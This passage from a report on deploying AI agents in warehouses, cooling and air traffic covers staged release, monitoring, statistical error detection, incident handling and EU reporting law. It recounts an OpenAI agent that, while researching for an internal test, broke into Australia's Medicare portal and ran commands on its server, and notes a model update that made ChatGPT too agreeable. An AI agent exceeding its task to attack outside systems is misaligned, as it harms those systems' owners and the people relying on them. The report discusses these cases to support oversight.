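Comparing the new version with the old one is also harder, because their vehicles share aisles. If the new version controls two vehicles out of 40, a bad route could delay vehicles that the old version controls, making both versions look worse. Sites also differ in their floors, layouts and working habits, so an agent that has run safely in a warehouse with wide aisles may cause collisions in one where people and vehicles share a narrow crossing.

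In a physical operation, the agent can instead start with one site, one shift, a light workload and actions that staff can reverse. Developers of driverless trucks similarly began with a few routes or private roads. The table shows this approach for the three invented agents.

| Agent | First live work | How staff reverse it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | Sending empty vehicles to charging points on a quiet shift | Call the vehicle back | Heavy loads and crowded aisles |
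| Cooling | Small set-point changes in one server hall in cool weather | Restore the earlier set point | Hot days with heavy server load |
| Flow | Delay proposals for flights at least two hours from departure | Cancel the delay | Storms that develop quickly |

A quiet shift should still have enough experienced staff to take over from the agent. Few people are in the aisles at night, but there may also be only one supervisor, and cleaners may work in places that are empty during the day.

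Each new site should begin in shadow mode. It can pass through the early stages faster than the first site if its equipment and procedures are similar, but it needs its own braking tests and its own list of conditions. At a physical site, rolling back means returning to conventional automation or manual work, so the company should keep the old system ready at least until the agent has worked through a full year.

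### The FAA's SMART programme

The FAA's SMART system is an aviation example of a staged release in which the agency expanded the area covered while people kept all the authority. SMART predicts congestion and recommends changes to routes and departure times. It uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI, according to Davis (2026), in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*

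The programme aims to prevent delays before aircraft take off. In May 2026, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said existing tools let controllers see 18 minutes ahead. AIN's *FAA Eyeing AI, Machine Learning To Optimize Airspace, Scheduling* (2026) reports that he wanted to examine 55,000 flight paths together and resolve conflicts in advance.

Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence competed for the work. Travel Tomorrow (2026) reported in April that a first version was expected in 2027. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) reports that one participant said the project was not focused on "safety critical functions". Thales and Air Space Intelligence said that controllers would keep making the second-by-second decisions.

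In June, the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence for a 12-year contract, worth nearly $876 million, to provide a new data platform for managing traffic flow that includes SMART as a tool. FedScoop's *FAA brings on AI, software partner for ATC modernization* (2026) reported that the FAA now expected SMART to begin operating by the autumn, and that the vendor expected to fully deploy both the platform and SMART within 24 months.

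FAA adviser Steve Fulton said some airlines were telling the agency "You're going too fast," an unusual complaint from the industry. Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues* also reports a plan to use SMART only for traffic above 24,000 feet at first.

The FAA launched SMART on 21 September at three airports in the Washington area. A 90-day evaluation was to follow before national use, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026). At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised to "slow roll" the system and said travellers might not notice a difference by Christmas, FedScoop reports.

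The agency expanded SMART to all 22 of its en-route control centres on 10 November, after a 50-day evaluation. A 90-day evaluation would have run until 20 December and included the Thanksgiving travel peak.

Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and send recommendations to the national command centre. The centre passes them to local facilities, whose managers decide whether to use them.

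By the time of the expansion, the FAA credited SMART with 180 route changes, or fewer than four a day. Ryan reports that each change saved an average of 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel. Even if none of the 180 changes caused a serious problem, that would suggest only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 60. The savings also don't show how many recommendations managers rejected or whether the changes delayed other flights.

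### Objections to SMART and the FAA's answers

The controllers' union said at the launch that it could not judge SMART's effect on controllers because it had not taken part in the design, testing or implementation, according to KRCU's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). The lawmakers wrote in their October letter that some front-line safety workers had received only a few days' notice of the launch, or none.

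The letter asked for much of what a stage gate should record: who approved the launch, whether the FAA had completed a safety risk assessment, how SMART performed in severe weather and system outages, and which measures would determine whether the evaluation had succeeded. It also asked how staff log the recommendations they override. The FAA has a digital twin that can show traffic on any day in the past 20 years, according to AIN, so it could test SMART's recommendations on past storms.

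On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the SMART programme. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that they questioned the decision to start in congested airspace rather than somewhere simpler. Their request is not an audit finding that SMART is unsafe.

US officials say the FAA carried out phased operational testing, employee training and assessments before the expansion, Davis reports. But 24 House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had received no substantive information proving that the FAA had properly validated the system. They asked for the validation data by 30 November and cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would answer the lawmakers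 directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI*.

The FAA's strongest defence is that people review every recommendation, which makes SMART much less dangerous than a system that sends instructions to pilots. Evidence is still necessary, because a busy manager could accept a bad recommendation and overload a sector. The agency could answer many objections by publishing its pass marks, its test results and the number of rejected recommendations.

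Three days after the national expansion, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop flights across the country for more than four hours. Ryan's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (2026) reports that the agency ruled out SMART as a cause because it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Bedford later told a House committee that a contractor's technician had been making a second attempt to install a router. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) reports that the network became unstable and a flood of messages overloaded old copper lines.

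If Bedford's account is right, the first failed installation was a reason to stop and investigate before trying again. Because of the timing, the FAA also had to explain that its new AI system was not the cause. Companies can make faults easier to trace by leaving time between an agent's release and other major changes to the same operation.

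## Monitoring and changing the agent after go-live

An agent can get worse after release even if nobody changes it. Sensors age, staff move warehouse racks, and a new maintenance contractor may write notes in unfamiliar shorthand. To notice this in time, the company needs to record what the agent does and set up alarms that compare the records with earlier results. It also needs rules for retesting the agent when something changes.

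### What to record

Suppose the dispatch agent sends vehicle 12 to aisle 7, which staff have closed, and the vehicle stops at the locked gate. Investigators need a record of every step from the information the agent received to the vehicle's movement.

| Record | What it shows in this case |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their arrival times | Whether news of the closure had reached the agent |
| Release number, covering model, prompts and settings | Which version to use when repeating the decision |
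| Proposed action | Whether the agent itself chose aisle 7 |
| Gateway's decision | Whether the gateway used the latest list of closed aisles |
| Approval or override, with name and time | Whether a supervisor saw the job |
| Executed action | Whether the vehicle received the job that the agent proposed |

The log needs separate entries for proposed and executed actions. If it contained only executed actions, an agent would seem to have no faults as long as the gateway blocked every dangerous action it proposed.

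The separate identity that CISA recommends for the agent also helps with monitoring. If the cooling agent and the conventional controller both send set points from the same server, and the log records only the server, nobody can tell which of them raised the temperature. When several copies of an agent run at once, each copy needs its own identity.

Logging can also fail without anyone noticing. In November 2025, OpenAI moved part of its service for developers to new software and left out a setting. It then lost audit records of changes such as new users and access keys until February 2026, when a customer reported the problem. OpenAI (2026) explains that a separate fault had disrupted its monitoring and that it had no alarm for a drop in the number of records. Engineers corrected the setting within hours, but they could not recover records of who had made each change.

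An operating company can catch such a failure by comparing two independent counts. If the vehicles received 600 jobs in an hour and the agent's log contains 450, either the log is incomplete or something else is sending jobs. The company should also keep its own copy of the logs where the agent cannot change them.

### Four things to monitor

A domain monitor checks whether conditions are still within the agent's operational domain and counts how often they leave it. If the cooling agent handed over to its backup controller twice last summer and 30 times this summer, it no longer suits the site, even though every handover may have worked.

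An input monitor checks for drift inside the permitted ranges. Suppose server load was above 6 megawatts in 5 per cent of the cooling agent's training records but in 40 per cent of this month's readings. The agent now spends much of its time in conditions that were rare in its training. CISA suggests statistical process control, in which engineers calculate a value's normal spread and investigate readings well outside it, often those more than three standard deviations from the average.

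Changes in language are harder to measure. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) lists semantic drift, a change in how words are used and what they mean, among the problems that can lead to significant errors. For the dispatch agent, staff could count abbreviations that never appeared in the test notes. Drift alone does not show that the agent is making more mistakes, so staff should usually start by checking its recent decisions in the new conditions.

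An outcome monitor measures results, such as near misses, overheated servers and late flights. These results are more direct evidence, but they can arrive late. If a repair agent wrongly closes a ticket for a spare pump, nobody may notice until the main pump fails two months later. Staff should also check a random sample of decisions soon after the agent makes them.

An override monitor tracks how often supervisors reject or reverse the agent's decisions. More overrides may mean that the agent has got worse or that a new supervisor is stricter. Fewer may mean that the agent has improved or that supervisors have stopped checking its decisions. Deliberately planted errors can reveal whether they are still checking.

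EASA suggests that regulators also ask how a company detects misuse and cyber threats after release. For example, if managers start asking the flow agent which runway to close, the logging system should flag the requests as outside the agent's written task.

CISA advises companies to set thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI operation. Otherwise, a manager may keep a failing agent running until the end of a busy shift. The table gives invented thresholds for the dispatch agent.

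| Monitor | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Vehicle positions are more than 2 seconds old for five minutes | People dispatch the vehicles |
| Inputs | Unfamiliar abbreviations appear in 10 per cent of a day's notes, up from 2 per cent | Staff read every note until the agent passes tests on the new ones |
| Outcomes | A vehicle reaches a locked gate | People dispatch the vehicles |
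| Outcomes | Sample checks indicate that the error rate has doubled | Agent returns to the approval stage, with four vehicles |
| Overrides | Rejections double or halve within a week | Testers plant errors and review the reasons for rejections |

A program should carry out any switchover that cannot wait for a person. CISA recommends putting the monitoring on the screens that operators already use, since staff could easily overlook a separate dashboard.

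### How long a higher error rate takes to detect

Suppose 0.5 per cent of the dispatch agent's jobs contain a minor error, such as a needlessly long route, and the company wants to know if the rate rises to 1 per cent. It can use a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, to assess the evidence after every checked decision and stop as soon as it is strong enough.

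The test keeps a score that starts at zero. Each result changes the score by the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at the higher error rate:

error: ln(0.01 ÷ 0.005) = +0.693

correct decision: ln(0.99 ÷ 0.995) = −0.00504

If the company accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 5 per cent risk of missing a real rise, the alarm sounds at ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or 2.94. At −2.94, the company can conclude that the rate is still 0.5 per cent. Five errors close together are enough to set off the alarm, and it takes about 585 correct decisions in a row to reach −2.94.

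When the true rate is 1 per cent, the score rises by an average of 0.00194 per decision (0.01 × 0.693 − 0.99 × 0.00504). The test ends at 2.94 in 95 per cent of cases and at −2.94 in the other 5 per cent, so the average final score is 2.65. Wald's approximation for the average length of the test is therefore:

2.65 ÷ 0.00194 ≈ 1,360 checked decisions

If staff check only a tenth of the agent's decisions, it makes about 13,600 of them before the test ends. About 136 of these are wrong, twice as many as at the old error rate, and staff see only about 14 of the errors.

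| Invented agent | Decisions a day | Time if staff check all | Time if staff check a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch, whole warehouse | 14,400 | 2 hours | 23 hours |
| Dispatch, 17 vehicles on one shift | 2,000 | Less than one shift | 7 days |
| Computing repair | 20 | 68 days | 22 months |

The company would restart the test after each all-clear. If the agent hasn't changed, the company should then expect one false alarm in about 34,000 checked decisions, or one roughly every six months for the 17-vehicle dispatch agent with a tenth of its decisions checked. If the error rate rises partway through a test, the score may already be well below zero, which delays the alarm. A variant called CUSUM avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero, but it needs a higher alarm threshold to keep false alarms equally rare.

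A repair agent makes too few decisions for sampling, so staff should check all of them. For dispatch, a conventional program could check every route's length and leave people to judge the rest. When an error could injure someone, both companies should stop the agent after a single case, such as a vehicle at a locked gate, without waiting for a statistical test.

### Which changes need new tests

The retest should match what the change could affect. The table gives a minimum for each kind of change.

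| Change | What it could affect | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Any decision | All simulator, manipulation and authority tests, then shadow mode and a staged release |
| Prompt or rule file | Decisions that seem unrelated to the new wording | All regression tests, then a staged release |
| Tool or permission | What the agent is able to do | Hazard analysis of the new action, gateway tests and authority tests |
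| Sensor, vehicle or cooling equipment | Stopping distances, delays and monitor thresholds | Site or hardware tests, with the thresholds recalculated |
| Site | Layout, traffic and working habits | Shadow mode, site tests and a new list of conditions |
| Supervisors' screens or staffing | Whether people catch errors in time | Planted-error test with the real team |

Staff may not recognise some of these as changes to the agent. For example, a contractor might change the format of its maintenance notes without telling the team that runs the dispatch agent. CISA asks companies to keep an inventory of their AI components and of everything that relies on them. If the inventory also listed the systems that supply the agent's data, staff could see whom to warn about a change.

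Small changes can also add up. If each of five releases raises the error rate by 0.1 percentage points, the rate doubles from 0.5 to 1 per cent, although each release looks almost as good as the one before. Testers should therefore compare every release with both the first approved release and the previous one.

CISA recommends updating models regularly with new operational data, which can correct for drift. But each update can introduce faults, so the company should release updates as numbered versions and not let the agent keep learning while it works.

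### When a supplier alters or retires a model

Suppliers sometimes change a model and then reverse the change. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and withdrew the update three days later because it had made the model too agreeable, according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). An operational agent running on GPT-4o that took updates automatically would have changed twice in three days. In between, it might have been more likely to accept a supervisor's mistaken suggestion.

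Using a fixed version reduces this risk. The company can also send the same 50 stored cases to the model every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. If the answers suddenly shift, the company should ask the supplier what changed and return the agent to the approval stage until it passes a retest.

Companies need to plan for a model's retirement by working backwards from the date it stops working. Suppose a supplier will withdraw a model on 30 June, and its replacement needs six weeks of tests, three weeks in shadow mode and 90 days of limited automatic work. The company must start by 28 January. If it learns of the retirement in April, it should plan to use conventional automation or manual work after June rather than shorten the tests.

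### Aviation's pace and the data centre's

In the European Union, an air navigation provider must notify its regulator before it changes the systems it uses to provide its services, and assess the effect on safety. If the regulator decides to review the change, the provider has to wait for approval. Data-centre teams may release software several times a day, using canary releases and rollback to limit the damage from faulty releases.

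Aviation's approach suits changes that could cause an accident, but it can delay a correction that would make the system safer. Frequent releases suit work that staff can reverse, if there is enough of that work to reveal a fault. If a team changes its agent every week but takes a week to notice that errors have doubled, it may not know which release caused the increase.

A company can use both approaches for one agent. It could allow weekly changes to how the dispatch agent shares out jobs, but require a formal safety review for any change to the gates, gateway or stop control. The weekly changes must not be able to weaken those limits.

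### Handling an incident

When vehicle 12 reaches the locked gate, the supervisor should stop the agent. Other sites that run the same release may have the same fault, so they should stop it too, or at least return to approving each job.

Staff should then copy the logs, prompts, settings and lists of closed aisles to storage that neither the agent nor its developers can alter. They should also suspend automatic deletion and ask the supplier to keep its records. Restarting the agent before making the copy could erase evidence of what it was doing.

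People can dispatch vehicles by hand while investigators work on a copy of the agent. If the agent uses a language model, the investigators should replay the decision many times, because its answers to the same input can vary. They should also search older logs, because the gateway may have blocked the same error before.

Companies should start reporting an incident while they are still investigating it. CISA tells companies to add AI failures and attacks on AI systems to their existing incident plans. For each kind of incident, the plan should name the person who will contact the supplier, the regulator and anyone affected.

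### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal and found a way to run commands on the portal's server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government documents to reconstruct what followed. The dates are in Australian time, but it was 18 June in San Francisco when the breach took place.

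| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency's security team sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Agency takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| Prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

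Slow detection caused most of the delay. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed past runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The flaw remained in a public website for 88 days, during which someone else could have exploited it. Services Australia rated the impact as low, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of old data for this and other incidents.

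ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, because a false warning wastes the recipient's time. But Services Australia could have begun its own checks, or taken the portal offline, while OpenAI was still investigating. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised and accepted that it is better to give notice with partial information.

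According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon also said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and had notified New South Wales of a later hack within 48 hours. This is the company's own account of one incident, but it suggests how much time such monitoring can save.

OpenAI had sent its first warning to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. An operating company could receive a similar warning about someone else's agent, so its published security address should reach someone on duty at any hour.

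### Legal duties after release

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system (usually its developer) and the deployer (the company that uses it) have separate duties. A company that builds and uses its own agent can be both.

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online text, requires providers to design the system to log relevant events automatically throughout its life. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act does not specify which data to log. Under *Article 26*, deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A year or more would be better for the cooling agent, because engineers need to compare this summer's records with last summer's.

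Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system. If they have reason to think it may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider, then the authorities.

*Article 72* also requires providers to have a documented monitoring system based on a plan. Where relevant, monitoring must cover how the provider's AI system interacts with other AI systems. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027.

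Under *Article 73*, providers must report a serious incident as soon as they establish a link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They must report within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Engineers should therefore preserve the faulty release and test corrections on a copy.

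Of the three invented agents, only the cooling agent is likely to face these four articles directly, and only if it counts as high-risk. The duties would then start on 2 December 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) describes a postponement of the high-risk rules in Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, but they apply only to high-risk systems, so they should have little practical effect before the Chapter III rules apply.

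Even for the cooling agent, Article 73 limits the reporting duty to violations of fundamental rights if the provider already has equivalent duties under other EU law. The Commission's draft guidance gives the NIS2 cybersecurity directive as an example, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, so the exemption would not give a data centre more time. It may not help a software vendor that NIS2 does not cover.

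A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system may become its provider and need a new conformity assessment. According to Steptoe, the original provider must then share documentation and known weaknesses, unless it had expressly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. The company should check whether the provider has ruled this out before building on a general-purpose model.

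Aviation's reporting duties apply whether or not AI was involved. Under EU Regulation 376/2014, staff have 72 hours to report any event on a mandatory list, which includes significant overloads of air traffic control sectors. Their organisation must notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of the event. If the organisation finds a safety risk, it must send preliminary results within 30 days and should normally finish its analysis within three months. Accidents and serious incidents require immediate notice to the national investigators. If the flow agent contributed to an overload, the provider should include the agent's release number and proposal in its report, so that investigators can look for the same fault elsewhere.
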